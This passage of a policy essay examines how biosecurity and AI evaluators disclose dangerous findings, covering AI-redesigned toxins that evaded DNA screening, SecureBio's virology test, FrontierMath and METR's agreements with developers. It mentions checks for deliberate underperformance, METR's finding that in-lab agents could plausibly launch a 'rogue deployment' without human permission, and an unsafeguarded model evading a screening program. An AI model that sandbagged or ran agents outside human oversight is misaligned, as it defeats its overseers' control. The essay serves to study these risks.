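Without a way to share the details, redaction would have kept them from the people most likely to use them well. Redaction might not have stopped a capable laboratory for long, since both teams had used well-known techniques and the board expected other laboratories to consider similar experiments. The board recommended publication but also urged the government to build a secure system for sharing sensitive findings, because it expected to see results very soon that would be too dangerous to publish widely.

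The board also wanted researchers and funders to identify dangerous work before anyone had results to publish. An external evaluator could apply this advice by agreeing before testing begins on who will keep any dangerous transcripts and who may ask to see them.

It is still hard to say whether the majority was right. No known outbreak or attack has come from either paper, but that would usually be true even if publication had carried a small risk of catastrophe. In 2016, after a much longer review, NSABB concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function studies posed risks serious enough to need extra oversight, and that existing policies did not cover all of them. This supported tighter control of a few experiments, but did not settle what to do with the results of experiments already done.

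### A toxin whose sequence stayed secret

In 2013, a team mostly from the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes the paralysis in botulism. They had discovered it through an infant's case of the disease. Doctors had antitoxins for the seven known types but apparently not for this one. The team kept the toxin's genetic sequence secret so that nobody could make it before an effective antitoxin existed, according to *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

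This arrangement was simpler than the one proposed for bird flu. The authors had chosen it themselves, the withheld information was small and well defined, and the condition for releasing it was clear. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* planned to add the sequence to the record once there was an antitoxin, much as a software company publishes the details of a bug after a patch.

Branswell reported that Fouchier was unimpressed and asked why the team couldn't have waited for the antitoxin and then published everything. David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, thought the discovery was important enough to share with other scientists promptly. Hooper had a point, since a doctor might see another case long before an antitoxin was ready.

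It was less clear who had wanted the omission. Scientific American reported that several US agencies had given opinions on the publication plan, and that the journal would have been uncomfortable without them. But in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (2014), a letter to the journal, the US health official George Korch denied that anyone had recommended withholding the sequence or set any condition on publication. A short note in the original papers saying who had asked for the omission and why could have prevented this confusion.

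Other scientists soon doubted the discovery. *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (Johnson, 2014) referred to the "purported" new type. CIDRAP reported that researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the University of Wisconsin later found the toxin to be less of a threat than its discoverers had described. An existing antitoxin could neutralise it, so the treatment people were waiting for was already available.

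Scientists without the sequence would have had difficulty finding this out. Similarly, when an evaluator withholds its elicitation method, other evaluators can't easily tell whether a reported jump is a mistake. It would be sensible for at least one of them to reproduce the result confidentially before the announcement.

### US policy moves from papers to funding

The day before NSABB reversed its advice on bird flu, the US government issued a policy on research that people could misuse. It required federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. A 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions similar duties. Later that year, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function work on flu and two other respiratory viruses. It lifted the pause in 2017, when it introduced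 a special review for proposed research that might create a pandemic pathogen.

A 2024 policy combined these systems and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research and gave the White House 120 days to replace the policy. Reason (2025) reported that the deadline passed in early September without a replacement. The administration released one on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late.

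The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. A new review body will check that borderline proposals don't fall under the ban. Both of the 2011 ferret experiments would probably be ineligible for federal money under these rules. Some infectious disease experts think the restrictions go too far and will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

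As of early December 2026, the new system is still being phased in. The policy gave agencies until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their own review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and reviews are in place.

The policy contains much less on publication. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for potentially dangerous papers, and authors should describe their precautions if a journal asks. It does not create the secure system for sharing sensitive findings that NSABB requested 14 years earlier. It does not cover purely computational research unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved, although a White House group will monitor the use of AI in biology.

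Refusing to fund an experiment avoids any later argument about publishing it. External AI evaluators seldom have this option because they test models that developers have already built. Their nearest equivalent is to decide not to train a model to be more dangerous just so they can test it.

### AI-designed toxins

Scientists who need a particular piece of DNA usually order it from a company. Many of these companies use software to check whether an order resembles the DNA of a known toxin or pathogen. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted to know whether AI could defeat these checks. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to redesign the toxin ricin. The tools changed the protein's sequence in ways meant to preserve its shape, and therefore perhaps its toxicity. Horvitz compared this to paraphrasing, and the work became known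 as the Paraphrase Project.

Two large DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to run thousands of the ricin designs through their screening software. Up to 100% of the designs escaped detection, according to *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds* (Ticong, 2025).

The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) recounts that Horvitz took a paper about the result to a workshop, where a White House biosecurity official told him he probably shouldn't distribute it. The researchers instead followed software security practice and told people who could help fix the problem. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, asked whom they could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they decided that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough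 to the problem to be told.

An evaluator could use this rule to choose which experts to consult about an elicitation method. It would work less well for rival developers, because a rival may be able to reproduce a result and still gain a lot from hearing that it is worth trying.

Wittmann said in a Microsoft Research podcast that all the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. To check whether the patches worked for more than ricin, the team then generated about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins) and tested them on four screening tools. The original versions of the tools varied a lot in how well they detected the variants, and in some cases flagged barely any of those that seemed most likely to work.

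*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that the patched tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to keep their original function. This was a large improvement, but the 97% is not directly comparable with the worst early result of zero, which came from ricin alone at two companies. The later figure is an average over four tools and many proteins.

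Nobody made the redesigned toxins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, said that making and testing them would be a useful reality check but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid it (Michigan Public, *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, 2025). AI evaluators face a similar limit when they measure whether a model could help with a biological weapon, because they can't ask anyone to build one.

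Later research has been fairly reassuring. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the four patched tools passed a harder test without further changes, and that the other two improved after upgrades. It also cites laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that current AI tools may struggle to make a protein that both works and gets past the patched software. But it warns that better design tools could eventually defeat this kind of screening altogether.

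Attempts at misuse also seem to be rare. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the researchers, told reporters that the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. But that figure excludes any dangerous orders that the software missed.

### Two years from discovery to publication

In about July 2024, nine months after the discovery, the team disclosed the vulnerability and the patches to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members. The public first learned of the problem from a preprint that December, and *Science* published the full study in October 2025.

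Deciding what to publish took far longer than fixing the software. Wittmann said the team wrote the original paper within a month, then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out how to release it responsibly. They consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who gave contradictory advice. Some thought nobody could build good defences without the details, while others thought nothing should be shared because the possible consequences were too serious.

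The team found it more useful to consider each piece of information separately. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author who works at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), said they asked what someone could do with the data and whether publishing it would change the risk. The AI tools were already free for anyone to use, so describing the general method added little risk, but a finished list of redesigned toxins might save a malicious person some work.

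*Science* rejected the first version of the Paraphrase paper because it was too vague for other researchers to reproduce. An earlier team had used AI to generate thousands of possible nerve agents, then published a warning but withheld the chemical structures, accepting that others could not reproduce the work. The Paraphrase researchers wanted other scientists to be able to check their results, so they needed somewhere to keep the sensitive data.

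The extra detail seems to have made the warning more persuasive. Alexanian said that protein designers who had read vaguer papers about AI and biosecurity found this one much more convincing because it included data. An evaluator that publishes only its conclusion about a jump in capability may not convince the people it most needs to.

### Who keeps the data, who decides and who pays

IBBIS, a non-profit based in Geneva, now holds the sensitive material in three tiers. The lowest tier contains the redesigned protein sequences. The middle tier adds whether the screening software caught each sequence, and the highest contains the code that produced the sequences. Each higher tier would save a malicious user more work. Evaluators could sort their own material similarly, for instance by separating the questions in a virology test, a model's answers, and the prompts that produced the best answers.

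Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign agreements that include non-disclosure terms. Alexanian said the process should let most legitimate researchers in. Applicants who are turned away receive the reasons and can challenge them. Other rules cover releasing material once the danger has passed and transferring it to another organisation if IBBIS can't continue.

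Microsoft funded the scheme with an endowment intended to support it permanently. Permanent funding suits data that may stay dangerous for decades, and it gives Microsoft less influence than if IBBIS had to ask for new funding every year.

In 2012, the bird flu researchers had no custodian, committee, standard agreement or permanent funding. The toxin researchers had all four, and a leading journal was willing to accept the arrangement. Their problem was also easier, because the screening companies could fix their software before publication and only a fairly small group of specialists needed the sensitive data. Health officials in dozens of countries might have needed details of a potential pandemic virus quickly, and a committee reviewing applications one at a time could have been too slow. Private agreements also don't override export controls, so the legal problem of 2012 could return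 with a different kind of data.

The arrangement is not fully independent. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) describes IBBIS as a neutral third party, but its technical lead, Alexanian, is an author of the study, and Microsoft employs two of the other authors and funds the scheme. This doesn't mean the committee will treat applicants unfairly, but a researcher who wanted to show the study was wrong would have to ask for the data from an organisation with a stake in it. An outside appeals panel would help, as would regularly publishing how many people apply and how many the committee refuses.

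The 2026 follow-up study also uses this scheme to keep its sensitive data at IBBIS. External evaluators could set up something similar for transcripts and elicitation methods, but they would need to be more careful about who pays. Microsoft was reporting a weakness in other organisations' screening software. An AI developer that funded an archive of dangerous test results would be funding access to evidence about its own model, which might contradict what it had told its customers. Several developers could instead contribute to a common endowment, with no say in who runs the archive or who gets access.

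## The virology test and the rules for reporting biological capability

Virologists learn many of their practical skills from colleagues. When an experiment fails, they show someone a picture of the cells and ask what to try next. In TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* (Chow, 2025), Seth Donoughe of SecureBio says that past attempts to make biological weapons often failed because the people involved lacked this practical expertise. In April 2025, SecureBio and researchers from the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC published the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well AI models can provide such expertise.

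### How the test compares models with virologists

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. The recruited virologists had almost six years of research experience on average. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and the team dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

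Virologists also took the test, but each answered only questions in areas they had named as their strengths. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Those figures cover different questions, so a fairer comparison is between o3 and each virologist on the questions that virologist answered. By that measure, o3 beat 94% of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 81%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat 75%.

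The correct answer to each question is the one a few experts agreed on, and individual virologists were worse at identifying that consensus than SecureBio had expected, which helps explain their low average. A model trained on the writing of the whole field may have an advantage on such a test. The score also doesn't measure danger directly, because the questions cover standard methods that researchers use every day, and answering them didn't require carrying out an experiment.

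The ability had been rising for some time, although the result looked like a sudden jump. The first model to beat the median virologist, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was released in February 2024, 14 months before the public heard about the result.

Models have improved since then. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every virologist who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, published after the model's limited release in June. That is about ten percentage points above o3's score 14 months earlier, a steady rise rather than a jump.

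Scores like these are easy to misread if a model refuses to answer. On a related test about especially dangerous human pathogens, Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered. If refusals count as wrong answers, a knowledgeable model with strict safeguards gets a low score. SecureBio therefore reports how often a model refused and which safeguards were switched off.

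### Whom SecureBio told and what it left out

The team sent its results to the major AI developers months before publication, as a software researcher would tell a vendor first. According to Chow, the companies responded in different ways:

- OpenAI said it had added new biological safeguards to o3 and o4-mini. In a thousand hours of adversarial testing, the safeguards flagged and blocked 98.7% of unsafe biology conversations.
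- xAI published a risk framework that acknowledged the paper and listed safeguards that it would "potentially utilize".
- Anthropic included the test results in the system cards it publishes with its models, but did not propose specific safeguards in response.
- Google declined to comment.

Only OpenAI described new protections that were already in use, and it might have added them anyway. Some of the models were already on sale, so during the months of delay, customers could use an ability that the public hadn't heard about. Telling developers first was still reasonable, since only they could change the models, but a deadline would have given them more reason to act.

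SecureBio published its method and scores but was more careful with the questions. It left a small part of virology out of the test because it considered the material too hazardous. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted in TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, describes the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body. Under its general rules for private tests, SecureBio tells developers a model's overall score but not the answers, so they can't train a model to pass.

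SecureBio's later reports show how an evaluator can publish an alarming result without its dangerous details. In one exchange, GPT-5.5 refused to help with a protein design task, then named several suitable tools anyway. SecureBio published the reply but replaced the purpose of the task and the correct answers with descriptions in brackets.

In a more worrying test result, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards reliably found a way to get genetic sequences past a commercial screening program of the kind that Microsoft's researchers had tested with redesigned toxins. SecureBio disclosed this but did not describe the method, except to say that it was already known and would be inconvenient to use in practice. This disclosure is enough to prompt a screening company to ask for the details.

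SecureBio decides what is too hazardous to print by consulting outside experts and using *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology questions a model should refuse. BioTIER divides biology into material that models should withhold from everyone, material for verified researchers, and related topics that are safe to discuss. This gives evaluators a convenient rule, which is not to publish answers that every model should refuse to give. But the rule works better for individual facts than for overall findings. A report that one model is unusually good at a dangerous task may contain no hazardous biology and still help a malicious reader choose a model.

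### The developers' tiers and Canada's default

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

| Tier | Who receives the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, the general method, the main findings, the study's limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as researchers, government agencies and other developers | The full threat model, the detailed method, elicitation techniques |
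| 3 | Those responsible for managing the risk, such as the model's developer and sometimes a government | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test questions |

For a test like SecureBio's, the public report could include one sample question with the virus's name removed. Trusted researchers could learn how the evaluator fine-tuned the model to improve its score. Only the developer, and perhaps a security agency, would receive a prompt that defeated the model's safeguards. The Forum would let that prompt circulate more widely once the developer had fixed the problem, or after a set period such as 12 months.

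Eight of the 18 items can change tier depending on the result. For example, an evaluator would normally name the model it tested, but the Forum advises against this if the model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Naming a model that is already public may still be worthwhile because outside experts can help fix the problem.

SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is a borderline case. SecureBio disclosed that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. The Forum warns against drawing undue attention to capable models with inadequate safeguards, so a cautious evaluator following its rules might have left the figure out. Publishing it still seems right, because only a limited group of trusted organisations could use the model at the time, and OpenAI could strengthen the safeguards before a wider release.

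According to a footnote, many experts wanted evaluators to publish their elicitation techniques, but there wasn't enough consensus among the Forum's members and advisers to put them in the public tier. The Forum suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation and the general approach instead. Evaluators should also state the computing budget, since an attacker would learn very little from it.

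Canada's AI safety institute wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?* for the AAIMES Network, an international group of government testing bodies. It tells evaluators to be as transparent as possible, with some exceptions, whereas the Forum would share information widely only when there is high confidence that this is safe. Evaluators should withhold datasets that contain hazardous information, adversarial methods that would help an attacker, and test questions that could leak into training data. If they keep a dataset secret, they should still explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps provide harmless synthetic examples.

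The two approaches would often produce similar reports. Both distinguish the public from trusted experts and developers, and both would keep a working attack prompt private. They differ more over moderately sensitive material, such as a detailed interpretation of the results, which the Forum usually reserves for trusted networks. Under the Canadian guidance, evaluators should also disclose conflicts of interest and give confidence intervals for almost every result. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

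Developers benefit from rules that keep alarming details private, because such details could drive away customers or invite regulation. The Forum cites proprietary concerns as one reason to keep training data secret. But there is a good case for caution in biology. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* explains that the company trains its models not to give the general public detailed laboratory troubleshooting, because it could help a novice do harm. An evaluator that published its most impressive transcripts would give the public the same kind of advice, and could not withdraw it once people had copied the transcripts.

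SecureBio, which is not a developer, withholds similar material. The Forum's rules don't always favour its members. The Forum asks evaluators to publish a study's limitations and to report results on public tests in full, even when those results are unflattering.

### What readers can infer from silence

The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when an evaluator concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Such results are less likely to help an attacker, and outsiders need the evidence to check a claim that may be used to justify a release. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, however, researchers may publish little more than its overall risk level. Each practice is sensible on its own, but together they make the amount of detail depend on the result, so readers can infer the result from the missing detail.

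Suppose evaluators test 100 models, and 10 cross a threshold for dangerous biological ability. If the evaluators publish details about every model except those 10, any model without details must have crossed the threshold. In practice, some reports on models below the threshold would also lack details, perhaps because the evaluator ran out of time or had signed a restrictive agreement. If this happened to 45 of the other 90, 55 models would lack details, and the chance that a given one had crossed the threshold would be 10/55, or about 18%.

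More generally, let *p* be the share of models that cross the threshold and *s* the share of reassuring results that lack details. If evaluators never give details about a dangerous model, the chance that a model without details is dangerous is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*). With *p* at 10%, the formula gives these results:

| Reassuring results that lack details | Chance that a model without details is dangerous |
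|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

An evaluator could hide its alarming results by withholding more of the reassuring ones, but the public would lose a lot of useful evidence. To keep the reader's estimate at 20% or below, the evaluator would have to withhold details about at least 40 of the 90 safer models.

If the evaluator publishes the risk level, readers already know that the model crossed the threshold, but missing details can still reveal which ability is dangerous. Suppose an evaluator tests a model in five areas of biology, finds a dangerous ability in one, and publishes detailed scores for only the other four. A reader who had thought each area equally likely now knows which one to investigate. The omission has created the attention hazard that the evaluator was trying to avoid. The Forum allows for such omissions when it says that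 some groups may wish to keep the specific area private, depending on their results.

Economists have studied a similar problem among companies that can prove how good their products are. If proof costs nothing, the best company provides it. Customers then think less of the companies that stayed silent, so the next best has a reason to provide proof too. This process, called unravelling, continues until only the worst company is silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two usual explanations for why unravelling often stops early. A silent company may have no evidence to show, or disclosure may be costly.

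Silence is harder to interpret when disclosure has a downside for developers. Suppose models' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and disclosing a score is as bad for a developer as losing 10 points. Let *P* be the score that readers assume when a developer says nothing. A developer discloses only if its score minus 10 is at least *P*, so the silent developers have scores between 0 and *P* + 10. Their average is (*P* + 10)/2. Readers are right on average when *P* equals this, so *P* is 10. Developers scoring below 20 stay silent, and readers assume a score of 10 instead of 0. If disclosure were as bad as losing 30 points, everyone below 60 would stay silent and readers would assume 30.

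This theory describes a sender who wants to look good, which fits a developer better than an independent evaluator. But an evaluator that withholds alarming details only to protect the public creates much the same pattern, and the reader's inference depends on what the evaluator withholds, whatever its motives.

Many people don't make that calculation. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Players tended to withhold unfavourable information, and many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. If readers of AI evaluations behave similarly, silence could fail to warn ordinary readers but still alert a well-informed attacker or rival.

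A lab's silence may reveal less to a rival when the silence could have several causes. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that can issue a warning only if it has evidence of danger. The most advanced labs withhold warnings more often because they lose the most if a rival speeds up. When the rival hears nothing, it keeps to its planned pace, since the lab may have found no danger. If a rival knew that an evaluator had completed a biology test, it would have fewer innocent explanations for a missing result.

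So far, developers and evaluators have usually disclosed when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* describes the evaluations that led the company to treat both that model and GPT-5.5 as having "High" biological capability. SecureBio published GPT-5.5's virology score even though it was higher than any expert's. Developers and evaluators might treat a much more dangerous result differently. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of results. Announcing the risk level promptly was useful, and OpenAI could release the details once it had checked them.

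### Choosing the format before seeing the result

An evaluator can avoid most of this problem by deciding what its report will contain before it tests the model. It would publish the same kinds of information, and withhold the same kinds, whether the result was reassuring or alarming. If it never published elicitation prompts or scores for narrow areas of biology, readers would learn nothing from their absence in a particular report. In the example with 100 models, a reader's estimate would stay at 10% until the evaluator announced the risk level.

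*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), provides much of what such a format would need. It has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, along with a three-page template. The criteria cover the exact version of the model, the safeguards in use, the elicitation method and the uncertainty of the results. They also cover which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the evaluator chose those scores before testing. Choosing them in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. In one example, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting ability, while a higher score means more testing is needed.

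STREAM lets a developer leave sensitive details out of a report if the developer gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party. This would partly satisfy the experts who want more evidence behind reassuring claims, because someone outside the company would have seen that evidence. But the evaluator should arrange the same outside review for every report, because if only alarming reports carried such a statement, readers could infer from it that the results were alarming.

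The same is true of a public register. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure, from full publication to a notice that records a restriction and the reason for it. The restricted material would be released once the danger has fallen. With the notice, people would know that a withheld study exists. The notice would reveal less about the result if evaluators registered every test and its planned restrictions before they began.

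The Canadian guidance already partly fixes the format, because its main exceptions depend on the test's design. A dataset about weapons is hazardous whether the model scores 10% or 90% on it. The Forum's rules leave more to decide after the test. SecureBio made another useful commitment in June 2026, when it launched a public dashboard of all its model scores. It uses one standard procedure to calculate them, so readers can compare models fairly, and they would notice if an important new model were missing.

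The Forum points out that even a general finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new biological threat. A fixed reporting format therefore needs an exception for extreme cases, although readers will be able to infer from its use that something unusual has happened. Evaluators can reveal less by withholding a whole category of results instead of one conspicuous entry, and they can still publish the risk level.

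Somebody must also decide when the exception applies. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* predicts that dangerous biological ability will emerge along a spectrum rather than at a clear line, and says policymakers still have to decide who can declare that a model has crossed a threshold. If the developer decides after seeing the result, it can choose the rule that suits it. An evaluator would do better to settle the format and the terms of the exception in its contract, before either side knows the result.

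## Agreements that decide what an evaluator may publish, 2024 to mid-2026

Evaluators already sign contracts with developers, but these contracts seldom set a report's format in advance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) explains that developers that share non-public information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. Those terms can determine, before anyone has found a capability jump, what readers will learn about it.

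### Who owned FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, built FrontierMath to test models on difficult, original mathematics problems. When it announced the benchmark in November 2024, existing models solved under 2% of the problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%.

o3's score on FrontierMath looked like an enormous jump, and few people knew that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could read most of the solutions. Epoch AI was free to test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark and did not receive permission until shortly before the o3 announcement. When it then acknowledged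 the partnership, it did not mention who owned the problems or who could see them.

In January 2025, a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew wider attention to the arrangement. Epoch AI replied that the contract had limited what it could say, but that it should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems, many of whom hadn't known about OpenAI's role. The contract only partly explains this, because Epoch AI acknowledged that it could have told them an AI company was sponsoring the work.

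OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI also denied using the problems to guide o3's development. Readers couldn't check either statement. Epoch AI's safeguard was a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. A model that had memorised leaked solutions should do worse on these than on the rest. But bruce pointed out in *bruce's Shortform* that the holdout set did not exist yet, so nobody could have used it to check the December score.

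A set of that size would also usually be too small to detect modest cheating, such as a gain of seven points from leaked solutions. Suppose a model scores 25% on the other 250 problems. The standard error of that score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 250), or 2.7 percentage points. For 50 equally hard problems, it is 6.1 points. The standard error of the difference is √(2.7² + 6.1²), or 6.7 points, so the two scores would have to differ by about 13 points to be convincing evidence of a leak at the usual 95% level.

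In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of OpenAI's o3, which scored about 10%. That score isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI may have used a stronger set-up and a larger computing budget, and Epoch AI had changed the set of problems. The lower score is poor evidence that OpenAI trained on the solutions, but it suggests that much of the apparent jump depended on elicitation.

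OpenAI has since commissioned harder problems from Epoch AI, which promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to tell the public from the outset. These are good changes with almost no risk, because a sponsor's name doesn't help anyone misuse a model. The original secrecy therefore had none of the justifications for withholding a dangerous elicitation method. The case also shows that evaluators need the right to disclose their relationship with the developer as well as the right to publish scores, because readers will trust a score less if the company being tested owns the test.

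### OpenAI's right to approve METR's reports

Donations fund METR, so it has less reason than a paid contractor to please a developer. But it still depends on developers for access to unreleased models, and developers also give it tokens to run those models. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the public report.

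In return, METR got information it couldn't have gotten from the commercial product. It used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. It also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about the model and its training. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

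Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed what it had removed from the published report:

- further details and specific wording from the assurance checklist
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August

Sato said that none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but two of the three cuts removed the kind of evidence that had made METR more confident, so readers were less able to check its conclusions.

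METR described its terms with OpenAI more fully that November, in its report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text for confidential information but wouldn't try to approve METR's conclusions about safety. METR made no changes that it considered problematic. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

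Under the agreement, METR could freely publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public. For example, it could have reported a released model's jump on METR's standard tasks without OpenAI's approval. But it would have needed permission to report a jump in a model that OpenAI kept for internal use, even though the public would have had no other way to learn about it.

OpenAI's review also took time from a short evaluation. METR first received a version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November. On 12 November, METR learned that a bug might have affected the final version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a draft two days later. If METR had found a jump on that schedule, it would have had very little time to rule out a mistake.

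The report relied partly on assurances from OpenAI. OpenAI told METR, for example, that it had shared any technique known to drastically improve the model's performance, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR published a summary of these assurances and said it had not verified them. It also used confidential information from OpenAI to support its assumption that models developed over the next six months would have time horizons below 20 hours. Readers could see the assumption and METR's own calculation, which gave a worst case of about 13 hours, but not the confidential information.

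### Four companies and the option to leave silently

With help from the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026), METR negotiated a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models as of February and March. METR could read the models' unedited reasoning, and the companies told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

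METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make one very hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

The companies received a draft one week before publication, as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. This improved on the OpenAI agreements because the companies no longer had a right to approve METR's conclusions, though they still controlled which of their facts METR could cite.

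Companies could still avoid bad publicity by leaving the project before they approved the release of their information. They could leave for any reason, and METR would not announce that they had taken part. This secrecy fits METR's usual practice. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) says that METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and that the policy covers its relationships with developers as well as their models.

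If companies can leave an assessment without public notice, the published results can make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join an assessment and three have dangerously weak monitoring. Two of those three leave, along with one of the other seven. The public report then lists weak monitoring at one of seven companies (14%), although the true figure was three of ten (30%). Readers can't correct for this because they don't know that anyone left. A company could also leave to avoid discussing a sudden jump in its model's capability.

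METR could have reported how many companies had left without naming them, but there are so few leading developers that readers would probably guess which ones. Companies might then refuse to join, since never taking part requires less explanation than dropping out.

### What the redaction statement told readers

METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies had not redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. This statement is more useful than an unexplained gap in the evidence.

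METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admitted that this judgement was subjective. The companies also removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mention these individually. A reader who disagreed with METR about the risks might have found some of them important.

A redaction statement could include more without revealing secrets. METR could have stated how many passages each company removed, what kind of information was in them, and whether METR had objected. Readers would then know whether a company had cut two trade secrets or 20 descriptions of its monitoring failures. The dispute over redaction became much more public in November 2026, after METR published a redacted report on Anthropic.

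METR also disclosed that its need for good working relationships had affected the project's design and some smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Cutting weak, irrelevant claims is normal editing and would mislead readers only if METR held claims that flattered a company to a lower standard. People outside METR can't check whether it did.

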